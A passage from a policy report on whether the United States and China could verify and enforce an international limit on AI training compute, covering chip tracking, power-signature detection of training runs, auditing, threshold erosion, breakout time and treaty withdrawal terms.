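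Four misses are too few to determine the limit precisely, and intelligence agencies may do better than one researcher. But the figure is based on the assumption that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Electricity records, too, are better at exposing large data centres than small ones. A data centre draws nearly constant power day and night, unlike an office. A 2023 estimate, which probably missed some Chinese sites, found that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts. Investigators could check that many one by one. But a site with 100 chips uses about as much power as a medium-sized business, and there are millions of such businesses, too many to check individually.

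Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips rather than searching for buildings. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Three companies make nearly all the fast memory that AI chips need. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Monitors at a few factories could record most new chips as they are made. China is building its own supply chain, so some monitors would have to work in Chinese factories.

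Chips already sold are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators to trace much of the rest, but think about a million might remain unaccounted for. If those chips were comparable to H100s, 1 per cent of them in one place could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days.

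Once inspectors have found chips, they can count them and install cameras to check that nobody moves them. Future chips might report their own location. Servers around the world would send signals to a chip and time its replies. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, a quick reply would prove that the chip is near the server. Each chip would identify itself with a secret digital key, so the method works only if nobody can extract the key.

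### Seeing what known chips do

A visitor to a data centre can count the servers but cannot see what they are calculating. Measuring vehicles at the gate, as American inspectors did at Votkinsk, would not reveal this either.

Baker and colleagues think that features built into chips could eventually give the fullest view of the chips' work. Each chip would keep a protected log for confidential analysis. Many chips already have related functions, such as checking that they start up with approved software. But each government would have to trust chips that its rival might have designed, manufactured or opened. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of training among the tools that are not yet good enough for governance. Scher and colleagues estimate that developing secure mechanisms would take two to five years, and that fitting them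 to existing chips would then take another one or two.

Network taps would avoid some of this dependence on the chip. They would record the traffic between chips so that analysts could compare it with the operator's account. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a schematic design for a gateway that would record this traffic. The gateway would supply raw evidence only about known computers, so finding undeclared ones would require other methods.

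Inspectors could also limit the speed of the cables. Training requires chips to constantly exchange large sets of adjustments to the model, while running a chatbot only requires sending out its answers. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping, say, 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything outside. The group could run an existing model but could not usefully join a larger training run. They think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to anyone's code. The 128 chips could still train a model by themselves, but at the speed used earlier, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about seven and a half months.

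### What electricity gives away

Training repeats a cycle of calculating adjustments to a model and applying them, and the current that a chip draws changes with each step. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current of a single H200 chip, the successor to the H100. They took 930 five-second recordings while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished training from running finished models and from other work with 97 per cent accuracy, including on models that were new to it.

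They then disguised the training in four ways. A hardened detector that had not seen the disguise being tested still caught at least 99 per cent of the training in three of them. It caught less in the fourth, but a second test for individual updates to the model brought detection back to at least 98 per cent.

A detector that learns from examples of cheating may miss a method nobody anticipated. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) therefore recorded only permitted work on an H200 GPU and flagged anything that looked different. The check caught at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained training. In continuous use, it found all 188 test episodes of training hidden among ordinary work, half of them within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

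The check depends on complete, untampered recordings of the permitted work. With one badly assembled set, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and gave no sign that anything was wrong. An operator who tampered with the recordings could cause the same failure. Kimpson did not test the check against an operator who adjusts the disguise after studying the detector.

The experiment was also very small, with a model of 168 million parameters on one chip. If a verifier fitted a sensor to each chip in a 10,000-chip data centre and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, it would receive more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. That rate is unreliable because it is based on a single false alarm, but a real system would still need to combine readings from many chips before calling an inspector.

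A single meter on a site's main power supply would be simpler but would reveal less. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculating together pause about once a second to exchange results, so the site's power use pulses. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a method for finding this pulse in simulated data. The method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs in five-minute samples, with false alarms in 1 per cent of samples.

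They also tried eight ways of hiding the pulse. The most effective one hid training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute samples, but over a whole day the meter still detected at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. With the pulse hidden, small test models needed between 93 and 267 per cent more computation to learn as much. If that held for large models, the 29,000 chip-days in the example would rise to roughly 56,000 to 106,000.

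Kimpson and colleagues have not yet shown that this works at a real data centre. In their simulation, one job used nine-tenths of the computing power, so the results are weak evidence of whether the method could detect a small run inside a busy site. Other equipment with a similar rhythm could also cause false alarms.

### Auditing the accounts

An operator could keep a record of every job its chips perform, so that inspectors could check whether the chip-time left unaccounted for is enough for a banned run. Over 30 days, a site with 100,000 chips has 3 million chip-days available. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs 29,000 of them, or just under 1 per cent, so the records must accurately account for more than 99 per cent of the site's chip-time to rule one out. At a site with 1,000 chips, the same run would take up almost the entire month and would be hard to miss.

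The verifier would test the record by repeating randomly chosen declared jobs on separate computers and comparing the results. If 100 declared jobs are false, a random sample of 1 per cent of all declared jobs has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one, and repeated checks would improve the odds. But repeating a job requires its original code and data, so both governments would have to trust the computers that do the checking. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". Researchers also still need tests that recognise code and data designed to fool such checks.

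### What people know

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology. The MIRI draft would protect informants from dismissal and prosecution, cancel confidentiality agreements that stop them from speaking, and offer them and their families asylum. Interviewers could check several employees' accounts against each other for contradictions.

Baker and colleagues are unsure how reliably insiders would reveal a violation, because that depends on how many people take part and how loyal they are. The Soviet germ-weapons programme employed tens of thousands, yet Pasechnik did not reveal its scale until 17 years after Moscow signed the ban. A secret AI project might depend on a few hundred specialists, so there would be fewer potential informants. An intelligence agency might learn of the project anyway but be unable to say so publicly without exposing its source.

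These methods matter most for the draft's research restrictions, because a few people with ordinary computers can work on a new algorithm. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that publishing ways to catch such people could also show them how to avoid detection.

### Why a fixed threshold weakens

A fixed limit on computing power becomes less effective as AI training becomes more efficient. Naval tonnage limits meant much the same in 1935 as in 1922 because the power of guns for their weight rose far more slowly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today with a ninth of that, about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, in two years. Sixteen chips that would take five years to train the model today could then do it in less than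 seven months. To keep the same protection, the draft's limit on unmonitored clusters would have to drop from sixteen chips to two.

The estimate comes from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of language models released up to 2023, so it may not describe current methods well. They calculated that the computation required halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Over two years, that range implies a threefold to 28-fold reduction. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone reduced the computation needed about sevenfold.

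The technical body could keep lowering the thresholds, but each reduction would bring in smaller clusters, which are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before factory monitoring or the supervision of known sites does. The draft would restrict research to avoid this, but nobody has measured how much a ban would slow the improvement.

Developers are also learning to train one model at several sites. A search for very large data centres could miss a run that used only a few thousand chips at each. The draft treats chips as one cluster, wherever they are, if they work together or if their connections exceed 25 gigabits a second. It also restricts research into better ways of distributing training. Inspectors would still have to discover that separate sites were working together.

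Another difficulty is that developers now use more computation after the main training run. They improve a model by having it practise tasks, and they let it calculate for longer before it answers. The draft covers practising tasks, which counts as training, but it sets no FLOP ceiling on the computation a model uses to answer, because it is meant to let people keep using existing AI. Scher and colleagues admit that it is much harder to verify that nobody is using an existing model for dangerous work than to verify that nobody is training a new one. They thought this tolerable because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research substantially. That judgement needs revisiting as models improve.

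Finished models are also easy to copy. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government that obtains a rival's weights gets the benefit of the whole training run at once. Many of the models that already exceed the draft's ceiling are free to download and cannot be recalled, so the draft can only limit further large-scale training. For models still under guard, Scher and Thiergart recommend strong security to stop the weights from leaving a data centre, and close monitoring of the site.

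### Breakout with chips in place

The draft lets members keep their chips, so a government that expelled the inspectors could start a large training run without building anything first. With 100,000 chips at one site, it could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours. Scher and colleagues do not expect a model of that size to be dangerous with current algorithms, but nobody knows what size would be. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP at the same site would take about nine and a half months, which might give the other members time to respond. Scrapping existing chips and the factories that make them could extend breakout time to a decade or more. Scher and colleagues rejected this option because the world would lose the benefits of AI systems it already uses safely.

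Breakout time may also shrink while everyone complies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower. The frontier stands still during the pause, but the supply of computing power keeps growing, so the later a secret project starts, the less time it needs to reach the frontier. In one numerical example, the countries can sustain cooperation for 18.9 months. That figure depends on the example's assumptions, but the mechanism applies to any agreement that freezes training while chip factories keep running. For a similar reason, the MIRI draft allows the council to cap the number of AI chips the world makes each year, though it does not propose a figure.

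## Whether Washington and Beijing could keep a training limit

Even if inspectors could detect every banned training run, each government would still have to stop its own companies from starting one, and remain willing to do so once the limit became a burden. China and the United States both already regulate AI, but mostly when a company releases a model. Training happens earlier, and a company may never release a model it has trained.

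### Who could stop a training run in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which polices the internet, is also the country's main AI regulator. It leads enforcement of the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. Before offering a chatbot to the public in mainland China, a company may have to pass a security assessment and file details of its model. The technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* that regulators can also inspect the training data and algorithms behind such a service. But these powers apply only if the company serves the public, so a company that trained a model only for its own researchers would largely escape them.

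A national standards committee has published guidance that comes closer to addressing the dangers a training limit is meant to prevent. In its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, the committee names models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments, and asks developers to check safety during training. The guidance is not binding, and Zhao notes that it gives outside evaluators no right to stay inside a laboratory while it trains a model.

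Other Chinese bodies control what a training run needs. The state planning commission reviews large investments, the industry ministry regulates telecoms and data centres, and two state-owned companies run almost the entire electricity grid. Most large technology companies also have internal Party committees that answer to Party superiors. These committees could report a banned project, though they presumably wouldn't report one the leadership had approved.

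China's regulators have experience with mandatory AI registration and testing that American regulators lack. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) writes that four years of these requirements did not dramatically slow Chinese AI. The rules were first meant to control information online and later expanded to cover companion chatbots, autonomous agents and the labeling of AI-generated content.

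Enforcement is uneven and often comes in campaigns. China's Cyberspace Administration said it had dealt with more than 3,500 rule-breaking AI products in the first phase of a 2025 campaign. Political signals also affect enforcement. Regulators tolerated the payments company Ant Group's lending business for years, then halted its $37 billion share sale in November 2020, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in public.

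### Does one-party rule help or hinder?

Pessimists argue that a regulator who depends on the Party cannot stand up to a company the Party favours, and that local officials will protect laboratories that bring growth and prestige. Optimists reply that once Beijing decides something, no court or opposition party can delay it. Both claims were tested by China's ban on bitcoin mining, which, like AI training, fills buildings with specialised chips and uses a great deal of electricity.

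China hosted nearly half of the world's bitcoin mining in the spring of 2021, when the central government ordered miners to stop. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which locates miners by their internet addresses, put China's share at about zero in July and August. In September the share was back above a fifth. Miners can disguise their addresses, so the sudden recovery suggests that some had never stopped.

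Some local officials also protected miners. Xiao Yi, the Party secretary of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, backed a mining company that used about a tenth of his city's electricity between 2017 and 2020, and had officials falsify records to hide it. A court sentenced him to life in prison in 2023 for bribery and abuse of power. His sentence shows that Beijing can punish local officials severely, but it came years after the offence.

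The central government therefore emptied the large, known sites within weeks, probably faster than Washington could have, but it could not find all the small ones. The same would probably be true of AI. If a limit applied only to runs that need tens of thousands of chips, there would be few enough sites for Beijing to send its own inspectors, as it did for air pollution after local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported their emissions. A limit of 16 chips, as in the MIRI draft, would make it rely on local officials like those who warned foam makers about inspections.

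All of this concerns companies that disobey Beijing. If the leadership itself ordered a secret training run, no Chinese regulator could stop it, just as no Soviet agency could stop Biopreparat. American courts, legislators and journalists offer more protection against a secret government project, but they can be slow. The National Security Agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk for years before Edward Snowden's leaks led Congress to end the practice. In both countries, foreign verification would have to catch a breach that the government had ordered.

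### What Beijing says about slowing down

Chinese leaders have warned repeatedly that people could lose control of AI. Premier Li Qiang told a conference in June that there could be "serious consequences" if governance failed to keep pace, according to AFP's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'* (2026). MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects many such statements. President Xi Jinping called in July for measures to "forestall loss of control", and in 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations wanted mankind to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

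MIRI takes these statements as evidence that China wants to coordinate. They do show that Chinese officials can discuss the danger openly, which would make a limit easier to explain at home. But none of them commits China to slowing or capping training. Several also call for a global framework with nearly universal support, which could take many years to negotiate.

In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, responded that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). In the remarks Xinhua quoted, he neither accepted nor rejected a slower pace.

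State media were harsher. The newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). Chinese experts quoted in Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) said that Americans for and against slowing AI both wanted to contain China. Global Times and Sputnik belong to governments with an interest in that conclusion, but Amodei's essay did urge Washington to keep restricting chip sales so that China would stay behind.

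Liu Chong, a Chinese scholar who has also written about nuclear talks, has since come closer to discussing a training limit. He works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a research institute linked to the Ministry of State Security. After the September summit he proposed that the two countries agree on a common language for AI risk, according to Newspim's Korean report *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*. They would decide together what counts as dangerous autonomy, which behaviour is a security incident, and when rising risk means developers should slow or stop training. Neither country would have to share its models. Liu doubts that fixed red lines can keep up with the technology, so he wants responses that change with the risk.

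Li Yan, who heads CICIR's institute for technology and cybersecurity, wrote in the Hong Kong outlet HK01 that multilateral rules could cap the intensity of competition or draw red lines. In the same passage she asked that competitors not cut off one another's supply chains, which is what China says American chip controls do.

Others favour a narrower approach. A paper from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, argues that sweeping frameworks may be unrealistic and recommends small practical steps. An expert quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China wants to limit the talks to high-risk matters such as cyber attacks, loss of control and nuclear command, so that security does not become an excuse to restrict civilian AI.

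In an interview from around the time of the Geneva talks in 2024 (Geopolitechs' *Zheng Yongnian*), the political scientist Zheng Yongnian hoped the AI talks would not turn into another nuclear negotiation, because people use AI every day and it spreads too easily for either country to shut the other out. He compared technology to a car that needs an engine and brakes, and said America had the engine, while China had built good brakes and now needed to work on its engine. He also thought China had a good chance of overtaking the United States. Someone who believes that has little reason to accept a limit that would hold both countries at their current level.

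### What chip dependence is worth

China still relies heavily on foreign chips. Before the May 2026 summit, Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, estimated in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China would produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power that year as American firms. He put Chinese models eight months behind American ones. The United States does allow some chip sales to China under licence, including Nvidia's H200, according to VOA.

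China's dependence on American chips means it would lose more by breaking an agreement, because Washington could respond by stopping the remaining sales. The threat weakens as Chinese factories improve. If Chinese output tripled every year while American output doubled, Chinese output would rise from 2 per cent of American output to about 10 per cent after four years and half after eight. These growth rates are invented, but any consistently faster growth on the Chinese side would eventually have the same effect. So even if Beijing keeps a promise in 2027 because it needs American chips, it may not keep it in 2035.

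The threat to cut off chips is much better at enforcing a high training limit than a low one. China could easily complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP with chips it already has. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs a thousand times as much computing, and a country short of chips would have to divert them from its other AI work.

Washington also has less leverage because it cannot threaten to withhold chips it already refuses to sell. China's minister of state security complained in September that countries with an advantage in AI were restricting others in the name of national security, according to The Insider, a Russian news site. Beijing has responded to the export controls by developing its own processors, so the controls keep China behind today but may also end its dependence on American suppliers sooner.

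### How firmly Washington could promise

A treaty needs two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 vote. The Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999, when it got 48 votes, and approved New START in 2010 by 71 votes to 26. An AI treaty with China would need many senators from both parties to accept foreign inspectors in American data centres.

Instead of submitting a treaty to the Senate, the president could ask both houses of Congress to approve the agreement by ordinary majorities, as Richard Nixon did for the missile freeze of 1972. A 1961 arms-control law requires one of these two routes before the government agrees to limit its armaments in a militarily significant way. Lawyers could dispute whether an AI model counts as an armament under that law.

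A president could sign an executive agreement within weeks without going through Congress, but the next president could drop it as quickly, as happened with the Iran deal. There has already been a similar reversal in AI policy. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

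Senate approval of a treaty doesn't prevent a later president from withdrawing. In 1979 the Supreme Court declined to stop President Carter from ending a defence treaty with Taiwan. In 2023 Congress passed a law that forbids a president to leave NATO without its approval. It could pass a similar law for an AI treaty, although no court has tested such a law. Beijing would also have to consider how briefly American majorities last, and a ten-year limit would have to survive at least two presidential elections.

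The Trump administration opposes binding rules. In September Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a different reason: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Verification could address Bessent's objection by showing whether the Chinese had paused, but it would not address Trump's, because a leader who expects to win has little reason to accept a limit under which neither side wins.

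Opinion outside the current administration is less settled. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter urging the government to support international efforts to slow automated AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it. In November Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. A later administration might therefore want a limit that this one refuses, but the limit might last only until the following election.

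### Laboratories the government does not own

Private companies train America's most advanced models, and the government learns much of what it knows about them from the companies. According to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), Washington nevertheless used export controls in the summer of 2026 to keep Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The think tank calls this a secret, de facto licensing system. The administration has not published the rules, and they exempt Chinese models that anyone can download.

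The episode shows that Washington can restrain a powerful company quickly when it is worried enough. But export controls cover transfers of technology to foreigners, and a company that trains a model in its own building may transfer nothing. The government would probably need a new law to ban the training itself, define the offence and give inspectors the right to enter training sites. An Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028, but a state cannot carry out a treaty for the whole country.

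Congress might restrict such inspections, as it did in the law that put the Chemical Weapons Convention into effect. Under that law, the government must get a warrant if an American company refuses to admit international inspectors. The president can also refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, an exception the treaty does not contain. AI companies would have more secrets to protect than most chemical companies and more money to lobby for similar restrictions.

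Beijing could probably stop a company's training run sooner than Washington could. American companies could challenge a ban in court, and while the case went on, Chinese officials would see that the United States was not enforcing a limit it had signed. But once Congress had passed a clear law and the courts had upheld it, a president would find it hard to exempt a favoured laboratory without anyone noticing.

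### What to offer and what to sign

Americans who want to talk to China about AI disagree about whether to sign anything and what to do about chips. The R Street Institute opposes signing anything. Besides its historical warnings, it argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, since the number of weights in a model is a poor guide to what the model can do. It also argues that lawful research looks the same as research that breaks a treaty, and it worries that finance officials, who lead the American side, will want a signed text to show for a summit.

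Inspectors can check a limit on computation by counting chips and the hours they run, which partly answers the point about tonnage. R Street mainly fears that one side will cheat unseen while the other holds back. That is a stronger reason to refuse promises nobody can check, such as the pledge on cyber theft, than to refuse a limit with inspectors.

McGuire also opposes a binding deal for now but has a plan for reaching one later. He thinks China will refuse real limits as long as it believes it can catch up. The United States could extend its lead from eight months to 18 or 24 by closing the gaps in its chip controls, he argues, and a China that far behind would want to restrain American AI. He points out that Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban only after the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened them. He would rather put pressure on Beijing than wait for a similar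 scare.

Japan's acceptance of an inferior fleet in 1922 gives McGuire some support, but Japan got something in return, and resentment of the ratio outlasted the agreement. His plan would also weaken Washington's interest in a deal, since a country two years ahead gives up more by stopping. He says no agreement could be verified today, yet expects a weaker China to comply because superior American models might catch it cheating. Better AI may help analysts, but they would still need access to a building to count the chips inside.

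Sebastian Mallaby, a writer at the Council on Foreign Relations, has proposed a bargain like the Non-Proliferation Treaty in which Washington would drop its chip controls as a reward to China. This might work, since China gave up nuclear projects in Iran when it was offered American reactors. But chips keep working after delivery. If China imported a million chips and then left the agreement, Washington could refuse to sell it more but could not take back the million, and those chips would shorten China's breakout time.

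Sheehan rejects any trade of chips for safety. Under what he calls "AI safety in parallel", each country would make its own systems safer for its own reasons, share some testing methods and learn how seriously the other takes the problem. He would give even an adversary a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable. He would treat binding agreements as a bonus. He argues that safety takes sustained effort, and that governments will do it badly if they do it only as a concession.

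That argument is convincing for testing, where a half-hearted evaluator can pass a dangerous model, but less so for a training limit, because a government can leave chips idle without caring why. China did convert its CFC factories, even though foreigners paid for much of the work. Sheehan accepts that parallel steps might not be enough, and one obvious weakness is that each country can stop when the steps become burdensome.

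The Center for American Progress wanted American officials to ask their Chinese counterparts in September whether they would consider slowing frontier AI development. It argued that the two sides need self-interest rather than trust. An uncontrolled American model could cause chaos in China and threaten the Party's hold on power, and the Party has no authority over the laboratory that built it. Chinese state television had also offered an opening by asking for "a distinction between what constitutes a genuine security threat" and ordinary technological competition. The think tank proposed starting with a narrow definition, a hotline, a working group, open publication of research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the two presidents.

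The September summit produced an agreement in principle on the hotline and a date for more talks. The two governments have not published a shared definition or a joint statement about losing control of AI. In October, McGuire said these limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The research proposal may also be harder than it looks, because methods that make a model easier to control can also make it more useful.

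MIRI's case for a verified halt rests on the claim that a country would gain nothing by cheating, because an AI far more capable than people would kill everyone, including the people of the country that built it. The logic is sound, but it deters cheating only if both leaders believe that such an AI would kill everyone and each knows that the other believes it. Trump calls the technology "almost completely good". Leaders who think the danger is small will see a very large prize in building it first, and a halt that lasts decades would have to survive such leaders in both countries.

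Robert Wright wants wider engagement between the two countries as well as a deal. He expects that engagement to produce "organic transparency", his term in NonZero for an informal supplement to official verification. Moscow and Washington limited missiles without much of this contact, but they had satellites that could count silos. Inspectors can see less of AI development from outside, so informal knowledge would be more useful. But it would take years to build, and the same contacts also transfer technology and give spies access. Mistrust between China and the United States grew after China joined the WTO, even though contact between them increased enormously.

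### Terms for a changing balance

The level of a training limit determines which country it disadvantages first. If the limit were set at the size of today's largest American runs, the United States would have to stop scaling up at once, while China could keep scaling up for about eight months before reaching it. If the limit were set at the Chinese level instead, the Americans would keep the more advanced models they already have, and China could not use larger training runs to surpass them. Washington would object that the first limit lets China catch up, and Beijing would object that the second locks in the American lead.

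Benefits could make up for some of this if the other side could stop them quickly. Renting computing power to China would work better than selling it chips, because the machines would stay in data centres outside China and their owner could cut off access the day inspectors reported a breach. Washington would first have to reverse its November restrictions on such rentals. China would want something similar to withhold from the United States, and could use its export licences for rare earths.

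The two penalties should take effect at about the same speed, unlike those in the 2026 memorandum between the United States and Iran. Linking chips and rare earths to an AI limit also creates a risk that a tariff dispute will end the limit.

Review dates let a rising state ask for better terms without leaving the agreement. Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the members had not agreed on those conditions by the end, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse.

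The members would need to review the training limit at least once a year, rather than leave it fixed for five years. One estimate suggests that the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a training run at the limit after five years could match one that would have needed 243 times as much computation with the original algorithms.

Washington and Beijing could adjust a training limit the way members of the ozone treaty adjust its controls. If those members cannot reach consensus, two-thirds of them can vote to tighten the schedule for a chemical the treaty already covers, and the change binds all members without new ratification. Under a similar clause, the Senate would approve the procedure once instead of voting on each new limit. With only two members, though, each would have a veto, so the agreement should say what happens when they disagree. The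 ceiling could fall automatically each year unless both voted to keep it. Deadlock would then lead to a stricter limit, although a government that disliked the result could still leave the agreement.

### Four months' notice

Most treaties let a member leave after a warning, and the warning varies a great deal.

| Agreement | Notice required |
|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years |
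| Paris Agreement on climate change, 2015 | One year |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Six months |
| START, 1991 | Six months |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Three months |
| New START, 2010 | Three months |

Finke recommends a four-month notice period for an AI agreement, shorter than the notice in nearly three-quarters of the 86 agreements in a study he cites. He has in mind a country outside the agreement that suddenly acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The members must be free to train again before that country overtakes them. He cites Epoch AI figures that put the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far at about four months and the fastest planned gigawatt site at 12 months.

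Elon Musk's company xAI said it built the first stage of its Colossus data centre in Memphis, which held 100,000 Nvidia chips, in 122 days. That speed is exceptional. xAI started with an empty factory, so it did not have to put up the building, and a gigawatt site is several times larger than that first stage.

A four-month notice period also leaves no time for discovering an outsider's project. If the members discover it three months after work begins and give notice that day, they are free of the limit in the seventh month. By then, an outsider as fast as xAI would have been training for three months, while one building a gigawatt site would still need another five. Finke's figure is therefore short enough for most projects, provided that somebody is watching for new construction.

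It gives the members much less protection against one another. A limit on training alone would allow a member planning to leave to spend eight months building a gigawatt site. The member could then give notice and have the site ready on the day its obligations ended. If it already had the chips, it would not need to build anything.

The United States and China would therefore want long notice of withdrawal from each other, but short notice when an outsider threatens both. One agreement could require a year's notice in ordinary cases and four months' notice if inspectors or satellites confirm that a non-member is building at the limit. Finke would include no right to withdraw if no such outsider existed. Even if one did, the members could raise their shared ceiling instead of leaving, and the inspectors could stay.
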